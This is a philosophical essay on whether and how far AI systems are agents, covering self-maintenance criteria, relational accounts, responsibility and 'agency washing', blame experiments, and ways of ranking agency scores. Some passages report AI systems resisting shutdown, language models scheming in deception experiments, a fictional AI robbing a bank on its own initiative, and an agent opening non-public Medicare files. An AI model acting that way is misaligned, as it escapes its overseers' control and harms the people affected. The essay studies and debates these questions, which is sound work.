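Steward's minimum is less demanding because an agent has to settle only how it does things. The traveller fixes the destination, deadline and price limit, and the flight program settles the airline, route and hour. This is close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. One objection is that the program's code and inputs determine its choice, so nothing is left for it to settle. Steward thinks that agency is incompatible with a fully determined world, and she is sceptical that people could build an artificial agent. But van Lier admits that nobody has proved that animals escape determinism either, and she accepts a weaker standard, on which it makes sense to call a system an agent if things appear to be up to it.

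In reply to the argument about goals, Jeff Sebo says that biology and upbringing shape human goals too. This reply succeeds against the simplest version of the argument, because nobody would have goals of their own if those goals couldn't come from outside.

Sebo's reply doesn't remove every difference, because people can examine and change the goals they start with. Suppose the traveller learned thrift from her parents. She can notice this, ask whether it still makes sense now that she earns a good salary, and start flying business class. The flight program may output a statement that comfort matters more than price, but it will keep looking for cheap tickets as long as its instructions require it. People also differ in this ability. Someone who grew up under oppression may find it very hard to question what she learned, and philosophers who discuss such people doubt how autonomous they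 are but not that they act. So the comparison that Formosa and colleagues make is a stronger argument against the autonomy of AI systems than against their agency. The remaining difference is one of degree, though at present a very large one.

Marion Korosec-Serfaty, another speaker at the symposium, proposed a difference in kind. Following Aristotle, she distinguished natural beings, whose purposes come from within, from artefacts, whose purposes come from someone else. But a child whose parents had her to take over the family firm also began life with someone else's purpose, and she can still want a different career. To rule out machine agency permanently, one would have to show that an artefact can never acquire a purpose other than the one it was made for.

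Evidence that a system had goals of its own would have to come from what it does in situations its instructions don't cover. If the flight program does nothing between requests, it gives no sign of wanting anything. If it kept working towards something nobody had asked for, across unrelated tasks and even when this made it worse at them, that would be harder to explain by assigned goals, although it might still be a side effect of training. Participants at the symposium disagreed about whether apparent resistance to being shut down is a sign of agency. Such resistance is weak evidence while the program still has a ticket to buy, because it has to keep running to buy it, but it would be stronger evidence after the purchase.

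### Keeping oneself going

The biologically inspired argument concerns the purpose a goal serves. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency and defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

The first is *individuality*: an agent must itself create the distinction between itself and its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Similarly, Barandiaran and colleagues say, people usually call a robot an agent because its parts are joined together and the whole does something its designer wants. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that some things must draw their own boundaries.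 Abel and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that a system's boundary always depends on a frame that someone chooses.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that an agent is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it. A cell is active in this sense when it pumps ions across its membrane, but not when it bursts because water has flowed in. Barandiaran and colleagues require the agent as a whole to adjust its exchange with the environment, so a muscle spasm would presumably not count, although it starts inside the body. The agent doesn't have to supply most of the energy for what it does. A gliding bird uses very little of its own, because it lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements. Barandiaran and colleagues also find problems with statistical tests of whether changes inside a system regularly come before changes outside it.

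The remaining condition, *normativity*, is that the agent regulates its activity by its own standard of success or failure, so that outcomes matter for the agent and not just for its users. For the simplest living things, the standard is whether they continue to exist.

The table applies the three conditions to a bacterium and to the flight program.

| Condition | Bacterium | Flight program | What would strengthen the program's case |
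|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | It builds and repairs the membrane around it | Its makers decide which servers, tools and accounts belong to it | It maintains a boundary that nobody else maintains for it |
| Interactional asymmetry | It swims towards food | It searches and pays, but only after a request | It starts and adjusts its activity according to its own condition |
| Normativity | If it finds no food, it dies | A bad ticket costs the traveller money and leaves the program as it was | Its survival depends on what it does, and it changes its behaviour accordingly |

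The program comes closest to meeting the criterion of interactional asymmetry, since its actions change bank balances and seat numbers. It is furthest from meeting the criterion of normativity. A program that had to earn the rent for its own servers, and took on lower-paid work when money ran low, would come closer, though the people who set this up could still end the arrangement or pay the bill themselves.

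At the 2026 symposium, Xabier Barandiaran concluded that living organisms meet these conditions in ways that current AI systems do not. Despite their linguistic abilities, language models have no structure that maintains itself and makes outcomes matter to them. He suggested describing contemporary AI as intelligence without agency. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), he applies the same idea of agency as organised autonomy to everything from protocells to humans.

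These conditions don't exclude machines by definition. The 2009 paper says the required kind of organisation is not restricted to living organisms, and Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the conditions don't mention being alive. Tomczyk uses this approach to argue that groups, and systems that combine people with machines, can be autonomous agents. If that is right, the traveller and her flight program together might qualify even though the program alone does not.

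Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, applied nearly the same conditions but reached a milder verdict. She told the symposium that reinforcement learning programs have rudimentary forms of identity, influence and goal-directedness, within limits set by their designers. She therefore preferred to speak of degrees of agency-like capacities. Researchers use a measure called empowerment to describe how much control a program has over its environment. Bergerot observed that this measure strengthens the case for influence by turning attention away from goals. A program might gain a great deal of control over its environment even if nothing matters to it.

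One can also question whether agency depends on self-maintenance. A hunger striker acts against her own survival, yet she is a clearer case of an agent than any bacterium. Defenders can answer that patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves too, as a habit does each time someone repeats it. They call this sensorimotor autonomy. The hunger striker might then be maintaining a way of life. But if a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough for agency, it is less obvious that software could never qualify.

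Butlin agrees that agents must be subject to norms and that norms alone are not enough, since a heart can pump well or badly without being an agent. But he thinks a system can get its goals, and so the standards for its success, from the right kind of learning history. By his account, the game program fails if it goes for the coin, even though failure does it no harm. Barandiaran and colleagues would say the standard belongs to whoever designed the game. More observation of the program wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both sides already agree about how it learned and what happens to it when it loses.

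### Denying agency and accepting the characterisation

All three arguments are compatible with the 2023 characterisation, because none of its four characteristics requires beliefs, self-chosen goals or self-maintenance. Formosa and colleagues call the goal-directedness of AI systems more apparent than real, but the "as if" in the definition of goal-directedness requires only the appearance, which they concede. A strict follower of Hattiangadi might object to the word "decisions" in the definition of long-term planning, since in her view a language model decides nothing, but replacing it with "outputs" would not change how the definition ranks systems.

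Someone can therefore say that the flight program lacks the kind of agency she has, and also that it has more agency in the narrow sense than a program that asks before it pays. She would be using the word in two senses, which is fairly common in this field. In 2023 the philosopher Luciano Floridi described language models as agency without intelligence, the reverse of Barandiaran's phrase. Much of the difference comes from their definitions. Van Lier points out that Floridi and his co-author J. W. Sanders had defined "agent" broadly enough to include an earthquake.

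Writers still disagree about whether to use the word for software. Cossette-Lefebvre thinks it encourages people to see AI systems as human-like and creates confusion about responsibility, trust and moral standing. Hattiangadi thinks the more immediate risk is that people will treat language models as agents, not that the models will become agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil advise caution on practical grounds, because people rely on machines and check their output, but trust agents like themselves with responsibilities. A traveller who thinks of a flight-booking program as an agent in that sense may stop reading the confirmation emails. Chan and colleagues worry instead that denying machines agency hides how much people hand over to them.

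## The view that agency is attributed by others, and the dispute over responsibility

Most of the definitions so far place agency in the thing that acts, so applying them means examining the flight program's behaviour, internal workings or permissions. Timaite and Castelle, two researchers at the University of Warwick who draw on sociology and anthropology, disagree with this approach. They hold that agency is a status people give one another, or a machine, in their social dealings, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. The traveller might treat the program as an agent while her bank treats it as a quick way of typing in her card number, and on this relational view its status would then differ between them.

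Timaite and Castelle object that Chan and colleagues, in their 2023 characterisation, avoid defining agency and instead list characteristics that are supposed to increase it. They call this approach "profoundly individualist" because it treats agency as something a system has regardless of its social context, and they say that researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI then followed it.

That isn't quite fair to Chan and colleagues, since in their view an approval button lowers the flight program's agency. But Timaite and Castelle are interested in whether anyone holds the program to account for what it does.

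### Grammar, accountability and licences

The relational view draws on three bodies of work. The oldest is linguistic anthropology, the study of how people use language in social life. In that field, Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and that it isn't useful to speak of having more or less of it. She wanted researchers to study how particular societies shape agency at particular times.

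Some languages make this easier to observe. An English speaker uses the same form for the boy in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", although only the first boy acts on something else. In ergative languages, the speaker marks the two boys differently. Timaite and Castelle mention that Samoan grammar sometimes gives clues about whom the speaker regards as an agent. An anthropologist can record these markers without first deciding what agency is.

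A second source is a book edited by two other linguistic anthropologists, N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Its opening part is titled "Agency as Flexible and Accountable Causality". Flexibility is the capacity to determine behaviour and its outcomes, and accountability concerns how other people interpret that behaviour and respond to it. Each has three parts, and the flight program can illustrate all six if we imagine a traveller who treats it much as she would a human travel agent.

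| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility: control | Determining whether a visible behaviour occurs | The program starts the payment |
| Flexibility: composition | Designing behaviour to accomplish something | It combines two short flights to avoid an expensive one |
| Flexibility: anticipation | Foreseeing how others will react | It expects her to dislike a 5 a.m. departure |
| Accountability: evaluation | Receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand | She complains and asks why it chose that airline |
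| Accountability: entitlement | Having a right to do something and to give reasons for it | It may spend up to €300 of her money |
| Accountability: obligation | Having a duty to do something and to give reasons for it | It must get her there by Thursday or explain why it can't |

These parts need not all belong to one individual. Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed and built. In the last case, flexibility and accountability are spread over the person, the car and the company, which is one reason people argue about who should answer for a crash.

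The third source is sociological. Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, argue that agency is a social status, "a socially granted license" to act. They recommend that researchers study when people start treating AI systems as agents instead of asking what agency really is. Two of them had already run an experiment in which people talked to ChatGPT and then filled in a questionnaire. Some participants regarded the chatbot as something like an agent and others didn't.

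A licence in this sense is broader than the delegation that economists study. In delegation, a principal gives an agent a task, whereas a society can license people to act even if they work for nobody. Anicker and colleagues add that not every entity can grant the licence. If the flight program treated a hotel's booking program as an agent, that presumably wouldn't make it one.

Timaite and Castelle also reject the sociologist Bruno Latour's more permissive theory, which counts as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens, including a hammer or a door closer. They agree with Latour that agency isn't located inside an individual, but they think his theory neglects power and accountability. Treating a door closer as an actor, for example, makes it easier to overlook the landlord who installed it. Anthropologists differ on this too. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology,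 researchers now discuss the agency of spirits, art and things, whereas in the 1990s anthropologists often imagined agency as a positive capacity to act and even to resist, which is closer to a property that someone has.

### What six definitions from the 1990s include

Timaite and Castelle then examined how AI researchers have defined agents. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most cited works, and followed citations back to earlier definitions and forward to later uses. They chose a few definitions they considered exemplary, including some from neighbouring fields such as robotics. They placed six of these, published between 1993 and 1997, on a grid showing whether each definition located agency in an individual or spread it over several entities, and which of Enfield and Kockelman's six parts it included.

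All six definitions included control and composition. Five, among them Russell and Norvig's and Wooldridge and Jennings's, included nothing else and treated agency as belonging to an individual. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of several interacting programs, wrote the sixth and described autonomy as a social notion. His agents have to anticipate one another's behaviour, and an agent that benefits from another's action may be expected to return the favour. Timaite and Castelle therefore found anticipation and obligation in his definition. None of the six included evaluation or entitlement.

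Timaite and Castelle don't present the six as a random sample, so "five out of six" doesn't estimate how common such definitions were. At least one entry on the grid is also open to dispute. Wooldridge and Jennings's strong notion of agency lets engineers describe a program in terms of obligations, yet the grid records no obligation for them. Timaite and Castelle could answer that an obligation written into a program's design is different from a duty that other people hold it to. That seems reasonable, but it shows how much the grid depends on interpretation.

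The grid does support the historical claim that influential AI researchers in the 1990s mostly defined agents without asking who would be responsible for them. At least some people in the field knew of an alternative. In 1997 Jeffrey Bradshaw distinguished "descriptive" accounts, which list an agent's attributes, from "ascriptive" ones, under which something may be an intelligent agent to one person and not an agent at all to another. He reported that many researchers found the descriptive kind more acceptable.

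Timaite and Castelle discuss recent work in prose and don't put Chan and colleagues' 2023 characterisation on the grid. If they did, it would probably look much like the five. Directness of impact is close to control, and underspecification is close to composition. Accountability would be missing because Chan and colleagues deliberately leave it out. Chan and colleagues would presumably accept that result and not see it as a criticism.

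It becomes a criticism only if accountability is part of agency. Timaite and Castelle state this condition at one point, when they say that the notion of agency in 1990s research is incoherent "if we take relational accountability as fundamental". The grid can't establish that condition, because the condition is the reason for including accountability on the grid. Enfield (2017), in *Distributed Agency*, names flexibility, accountability, intentionality and causality as key elements of agency, and adding the last two to the grid might have made the older definitions look less deficient.

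### Does disagreement show that there is no fact?

There may be a correct answer to whether ChatGPT is an agent, even though people disagree about it and languages mark agents in different ways. Two doctors may disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and a biopsy can show that one of them was wrong. Similarly, English speakers say that the sun rises, but their grammar is not evidence of which body moves.

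The relational view needs the further premise that being an agent *consists in* being treated as one. Some things do work like this. A piece of printed paper is a €20 note because people and institutions accept it as one, and analysing the ink would not reveal its value. Sharon Krause, in an essay on agency as a political concept, observes that many people accept that social factors condition agency but few accept that they help to constitute it. Wealth, law and other people's expectations affect what the traveller can do, but agency could still be her own capacity, just as altitude affects how fast a runner runs without making speed a social status.

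Timaite and Castelle do assert the stronger premise, that agency is meaningless without reference to social accountability. They argue that answering for something requires someone to answer to, and that a conception of agency that includes accountability fits a wide range of human cultures. The first point is true of accountability, but it doesn't show that agency requires accountability. The second could be good evidence about what most people mean by "agency", but it has less force against Chan and colleagues, who say they are using the word in a narrow sense for one class of systems.

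The case of a sailor who builds a raft alone on an uninhabited island makes the premise that agency is attributed by others look doubtful. Nobody evaluates what he does, grants him a right to the timber or expects anything of him, yet he seems to be exercising agency. A relationalist could reply that he still holds himself to standards he learned from others, or that other people would hold him to account if they found him. The second reply concedes much of the objection, because what people would do on finding him presumably depends on what he is like.

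It also seems possible to be held accountable without being an agent. European courts in the Middle Ages and after sometimes tried pigs for killing people. The pigs had accountability of a kind, since the courts evaluated their behaviour and punished them. Few people would now say that the trials made the pigs agents. It is more natural to say that the courts were mistaken, which is possible only if agency depends on something besides how others treat the pigs.

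Timaite and Castelle face a similar difficulty when they discuss experiments on whether language models deceive people. Some researchers tell a model that it wants something and then report that it schemes to get it. Timaite and Castelle say that by their own theory such models are agents, but only for the researchers who ascribe agency to them. They compare these researchers to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a people of central Africa, who used divination to find the hidden causes of misfortune. The comparison suggests that the researchers are wrong about something. Perhaps their only mistake is to assume at the start what they claim to discover, which would be bad science on any theory of agency. But if the models really are agents for these researchers, it is hard to say that the researchers are wrong to call them agents.

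Capacities still matter if agency is compared to a licence. Timaite and Castelle's example is the self-driving car, which California has licensed to operate in a restricted area under an insurance regime, and whose licence it has also revoked. The regulator has to look at how the cars drive, or the licence would be no guide to which cars should be on the road. So even if "agency" names the licence, regulators need another word for what they examine before granting it. Kockelman's own criticism of language models is also partly about capacities. He thinks the models have access only to the words around a word, and little or no access to the situation or the things the words refer to.

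Part of this dispute may therefore be about whether "agency" should name the property or the role, since other people can give a role and take it away. On the relational account of the role, the flight program is an agent when people authorise it to act and hold someone to account for the result. Someone who accepts this could still ask how much the program can do without instructions.

Not all the social theorists rule out such questions. Enfield (2007), in *Comment on 'Agency'*, finds a compelling theme in the "degree and type of agency" speakers may have when they produce an utterance. Timaite and Castelle themselves say that people increasingly ascribe agency to machines. On a purely relational view, this would seem to be one sense in which machines really are becoming more agentic.

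### Who answers when an agent does harm?

The political argument for the relational view is easier to accept than the philosophical one. Timaite and Castelle think that companies benefit if the public believes their products have agency, because blame can then shift from the company to a neural network that nobody can interrogate. They call this "agency washing". It would be especially dangerous if the law treated AI agents as persons, since a company could then say that the agent, not the company, did the damage. They think lawmakers are unlikely to do this soon.

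As early as 1994, the sociologist Monica Casper warned that attributing agency to non-humans might deflect attention from human power and accountability. In 2020 Daniel Leufer similarly described AI agency as a myth that masks human agency. According to Chan and colleagues' account of his argument, talking about AI systems as if they were people makes the technology seem mysterious, encourages the belief that the systems came to be the way they are without human intervention, and hides the often exploited workers whose labour the systems depend on.

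Chan and colleagues strongly agree with all of these points but draw the opposite conclusion. They see these problems, along with the risk of handing over control without anyone noticing, as reasons to examine the agency of AI systems. They add that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility from humans to the system.

Chan and colleagues compare this to employment. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and nobody thinks this means the employee is not an agent. In their view, a developer may be to blame for releasing a harmful system, but so may a company culture that rewards speed or an economic incentive that every competitor faces.

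The comparison shows that one party can have agency while another is responsible, but it is less useful for working out when this is so. In a claim of negligent hiring, the employer is at fault for hiring or keeping someone she should have known was unsuitable. If she checked the references carefully and the employee then did something nobody could have foreseen, the claim may fail. This is awkward for Chan and colleagues, who chose the word "agency" partly to draw attention to systems that surprise competent developers.

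Vicarious liability fits their position better. This doctrine makes an employer liable for many of the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholarship that applies the doctrine to AI agents, which, unlike human employees, have no money of their own. A person injured by a careless delivery driver can sue both the driver and the firm that employs him, but she can't recover anything from the firm's software.

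Chan and colleagues and their critics therefore largely agree that humans should answer for what these systems do, but they disagree about how the word "agency" affects listeners. If most people take the word to imply accountability, as Timaite and Castelle's cultural argument suggests, then a company can mislead the public by calling its product an agent, even if the researchers who introduced the technical sense explained it clearly. This argument depends only on how people react to the word, not on the premise that agency consists in being treated as an agent.

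In a 2022 survey about fictional AI robots, cited by Chan and colleagues, Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found that people did not typically regard AI systems as moral agents and tended to place moral responsibility on developers. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, review more mixed evidence. People blamed the machine more than the human in some studies and less in others. A 2024 study by Minjoo Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed the system more and held the human less accountable, as critics of the word "agency" fear.

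### Experiments on causality and blame

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with participants in the United Kingdom and the United States, whom they recruited through an online platform. The first experiment had 50 participants and the others had roughly 160 each. Each participant read a short story in which someone hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame every party fully.

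In the first story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to rob the bank. The average causality rating was 80 for the system and 42 for Brown, and the average blame rating was 78 for the system and 45 for Brown. Carro and Lagnado report effect sizes of 0.78 for causality and 0.66 for blame. An effect size divides the difference in averages by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

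The second experiment varied what Carro and Lagnado call the AI's agency. In the low-agency version, Brown tells the system both to make money and to do it by infiltrating the bank. The medium-agency version repeats the first story and adds a detail about Brown's political ambitions. In the high-agency version, Brown only mentions that he needs money for a political campaign, and the system forms the goal of acquiring money and influence for itself. The system carries out the hack in all three. In the 2023 characterisation's terms, the experiment therefore varied something close to underspecification and held directness of impact fixed.

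A fourth experiment added the system's developer to the low-agency and medium-agency stories. The table gives the average blame ratings from both experiments.

| Story | AI system | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | 47 | 87 | not in the story |
| Medium agency | 74 | 50 | not in the story |
| High agency | 73 | 49 | not in the story |
| Low agency, with developer | 49 | 88 | 78 |
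| Medium agency, with developer | 68 | 36 | 82 |

When the system chose the means, participants blamed it much more and the user much less. Between low and medium agency, the effect size was 0.86 for the rise in the system's blame and 1.36 for the fall in the user's. Causality ratings rose from 62 to 80 for the system and fell from 82 to 51 for the user. Letting the system choose its goal as well made no significant further difference. This seems surprising, since a machine that robs a bank to become powerful is much more alarming than one that takes a vague request too far.

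The experiment can't separate the effect of the machine's agency from the effect of the user's innocence, so the fall in the user's blame is weaker evidence of deflection than it looks. In the low-agency story Brown is a "malicious user" who orders a crime, while in the medium-agency story he makes a careless but innocent request. He would deserve less blame in the second story even if the thief were a human assistant.

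Participants' ratings of the developer bear more directly on the charge of agency washing. They rated the developer's blame at 78 when the system had low agency and 82 when it had medium agency, a difference that was not significant. So there was no sign that they blamed the developer less when the system had more agency. In the medium-agency story, they blamed the developer more than the system that had carried out the hack (effect size 0.46). Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does.

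That conclusion applies to the developers in these stories, who had both behaved badly. In the low-agency story, the developer released the system to beat competitors even though tests had shown that it could suggest ways of attacking banks. In the medium-agency story, the developer had skipped adequate security tests. A company that had tested its system thoroughly and was still surprised would be a harder case, and Chan and colleagues' account of agency makes that case the most pressing. It is also possible that medium agency did reduce the developer's blame, but that the change in misconduct cancelled out the reduction.

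In the medium-agency story, adding the developer reduced the user's average blame rating from 50 to 36 but did not significantly change the system's. In this version Brown also went shopping and left the system unsupervised, which one would expect to increase his blame.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown carried out the theft. When Brown independently decided to rob the bank after an AI had told him to make money quickly, participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI system when it had made the same decision (effect size 0.94). People therefore seem willing to blame a machine, but less than they blame a person who does the same thing. When one party explicitly ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role.

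In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI system into a language model that plans and an "agentic tool" that acts. In the medium-agency version, participants gave the tool 79 for blame, the language model 70 and the user 28. The user got 50 when the story described the system as a single thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over the components and so left less for the human. If so, a company's lawyer might help the company more by describing the system's components in detail than by calling the system an agent.

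None of these experiments changed only the word used for the system. A direct test of agency washing would compare how much people blame the company after reading one of two descriptions of an incident, identical except that one attributes it to "our agent" and the other to "our software". Carro and Lagnado also note that they measured what people in two rich countries said about fictional cases, not how people behave when real money is at stake.

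The results help with the philosophical question. Anicker and colleagues want researchers to study when people treat machines as agents, and these participants did so fairly systematically, with ratings that depended on who had chosen the means. People who attribute agency seem to be responding to some feature of the arrangement, which is easier to explain if the arrangement really has that feature.

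### A chatbot's refund advice and an agent in the Medicare files

Courts and parliaments have to decide whom to question, regardless of which theory of agency is right. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered advice that a chatbot on the airline's website gave Jake Moffatt after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

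The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

In this case, a company did what Timaite and Castelle fear and tried to distance itself from what its software had told a customer. The attempt failed, and the tribunal didn't need a theory of agency to reject it. But this was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot had very little agency in the 2023 sense. It gave information, and Moffatt bought the ticket himself. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it didn't have to consider a system that did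 something its operator had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

In the second case, an agent opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary hearing about it in October 2026. People from the company had to give an account, which is what both Timaite and Castelle and Chan and colleagues would want. However, a hearing doesn't settle who is liable. Parliamentarians would have reason to question the developer even if they thought the agent had acted entirely by itself, because the developer can explain how the agent works and can change it.

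## Whether agency comes in degrees that can be compared

A law that put stricter duties on more agentic systems would need a way to compare how much agency systems have, as would anyone who claims that this year's products are more agentic than last year's. Chan and colleagues characterise a system as having more agency the more it has of underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. But they don't say which of two systems has more agency when one acts more directly and the other plans further ahead.

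### Four scores for three systems

The scores below are invented, on the assumption that someone could score each characteristic from 0 to 1. The factory robot welds car doors along a path that engineers programmed, the chatbot answers questions, and the coding agent writes programs and runs them through a shell on a real computer.

| System | Underspecification | Directness | Goal-directedness | Planning |
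|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chatbot | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coding agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The coding agent beats the chatbot on all four characteristics, so it is more agentic however much weight one gives to each. It would still be more agentic if the two had tied on three characteristics and the agent had been higher on the remaining one. If a₁ to a₄ are the scores of system A and b₁ to b₄ those of system B, then A is more agentic than B when

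aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i

The 2023 characterisation doesn't rank either the robot or the chatbot above the other, because neither passes this test. The robot scores far higher on directness and goal-directedness, but the chatbot needs fewer instructions and plans slightly better. The characterisation doesn't rank the coding agent above the robot either, because the robot scores 0.9 to the agent's 0.8 on two characteristics.

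Mathematicians call this a partial order because it ranks some pairs but not others. Systems in an unranked pair are not tied. If the robot and the chatbot were tied, raising the chatbot's planning score slightly, say from 0.4 to 0.45, would give it more agency than the robot. Instead, the improved chatbot outranks the old one but remains unranked against the robot, because it still scores lower than the robot on directness and goal-directedness.

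Unranked pairs would be very common if the four characteristics varied independently. For two randomly chosen systems with no tied scores, the chance that the first scores higher on all four is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, so the chance that either outranks the other is 1 in 8. With the seven dimensions in Chai and Railton's profiles, that chance would fall to 1 in 64.

A better language model will often need fewer instructions and also plan better, which makes rankings more frequent among real systems than among random draws. Deliberate trade-offs make them rarer. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) advise designers in regulated fields to let a program change less when it works unsupervised, since people have less chance to catch its errors, and to require more human involvement when it can alter official records. If one design works unsupervised but can change little,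 and another can alter official records but needs more human involvement, neither ranks above the other on those two dimensions.

The partial order is most useful for comparing versions of one system. Chan and colleagues' abstract discusses what increases the agency of "a given algorithmic system", and their comparison between a search engine and an automatic literature reviewer keeps the task the same. If the flight program's owner removes the approval step, directness rises and the other scores don't change, so the new version ranks above the old one and can be called more agentic. Laura Ahearn's complaint that agency is not a measurable quantity has less force here, because the comparison needs no unit.

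### Averages, products and "especially in combination"

Anyone who wants to rank every pair has to turn four scores into one. Three simple ways to do this are to average the scores, multiply them, or take the smallest.

| System | Average | Product | Smallest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | 0.55 | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| Chatbot | 0.45 | 0.028 | 0.2 |
| Coding agent | 0.775 | 0.358 | 0.7 |

All three rules rank the coding agent first, even though it doesn't exceed the robot on every characteristic. The average ranks the robot above the chatbot, and the other two rules reverse that order. If no score is zero, the average and the product always match the partial order on the pairs it ranks. They can therefore differ from each other only on pairs it leaves unranked, where the result depends on the rule as well as on the systems.

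Averaging treats a tenth of a point of directness as worth the same as a tenth of a point of planning. The result also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a second rater agrees that the robot acts most directly, the coding agent less so and the chatbot least, but gives the chatbot 0.7 for directness instead of 0.2 because people often do what it suggests. The order on every characteristic is unchanged, so the partial order is too, but the chatbot's average rises to 0.575, above the robot's.

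Comparing systems by the product of their scores doesn't require a common unit, but it does require a meaningful zero. If a rater doubled every system's score for planning, every product would double and the ranking would stay the same. In this example the products are very close. If the robot had scored 0.35 for planning instead of 0.3, its product would be slightly higher than the chatbot's.

Chan and colleagues say that the characteristics increase agency "especially in combination". An average can't capture this, because adding 0.1 to a system's directness score always raises its average by 0.025, whatever its other scores are. If the scores are multiplied instead, the same 0.1 adds 0.014 to the chatbot's total and 0.045 to the coding agent's. Multiplying fits their concerns better, because letting a system act without approval matters more if the system also chooses its own methods and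 plans far ahead.

However, using only the product makes every characteristic necessary, because a single zero makes the total zero, whereas "especially" suggests that a characteristic also counts by itself. Adding the average to the product would let each characteristic count alone and count for more alongside the others. Under that rule, the robot scores 0.574 and the chatbot 0.478, so the robot again ranks higher. The phrase therefore supports some interaction between the characteristics, but it doesn't settle which of these two systems is more agentic.

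Their claim that factory robots have no agency also fits a product better than an average. A property that comes in degrees can still be absent. If the robot scored 0 for underspecification because engineers had specified every movement, its product would be 0, but its average would still be 0.525, higher than the chatbot's.

But this reading makes some underspecification a necessary condition for agency, and Chan and colleagues wanted to avoid yes-or-no conditions. It also depends on the robot's score being exactly zero. If the score were 0.1, the robot would have nearly as much agency as the chatbot, and it would be arbitrary to grant the chatbot a little agency and the robot none. The more charitable reading, that the robot has very little agency, is consistent with agency coming in degrees but sets no threshold for too little agency.

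Dung thinks there may be no fact about which of two agents has more agency overall, and so would presumably stop at the partial order. The 2023 paper does not require going further. A combined score is useful to someone who must act on a single number, but they have to choose the weights according to their purpose.

### Other dimensions and the rankings they give

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems on a different set of four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, measured on a scale they adapted from one for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and causally affect the environment. Goal complexity rises from pursuing a single goal fairly directly, through balancing and ordering many subgoals, to generating goals of the system's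 own. Generality ranges from one specialty, such as a single game, to every cognitive task humans perform.

They rated four systems. The models are old by now, but the pattern of the ratings is still instructive.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
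| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Of the six possible pairs among AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude and the car, three can be ranked. Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the car ranks above AlphaGo. The car and Claude are unranked because the car has more autonomy and efficacy, but Claude can do more kinds of tasks. The car's levels average 3.5 and Claude's 3.25, but the averages would be equal if generality counted double. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-cornered shape and don't calculate a total.

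Generality has no direct equivalent among the four characteristics from 2023, and without it the car would outrank Claude outright. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include it because a general system can spread risks from one area of life to another and might replace more human workers. These are good practical reasons for a regulator to care about generality, but they don't show that the car has less agency because it can do fewer kinds of tasks.

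They do combine two scores within efficacy. One is how much a system can change its environment, from observing only to constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact. The other is the kind of environment, which can be simulated, "mediated" (the system affects the outside world only through people) or physical. They present the results as a grid of twelve cells, which amounts to this rule:

efficacy = 0 if the system can only observe; otherwise impact (1, 2 or 3) + environment (0, 1 or 2)

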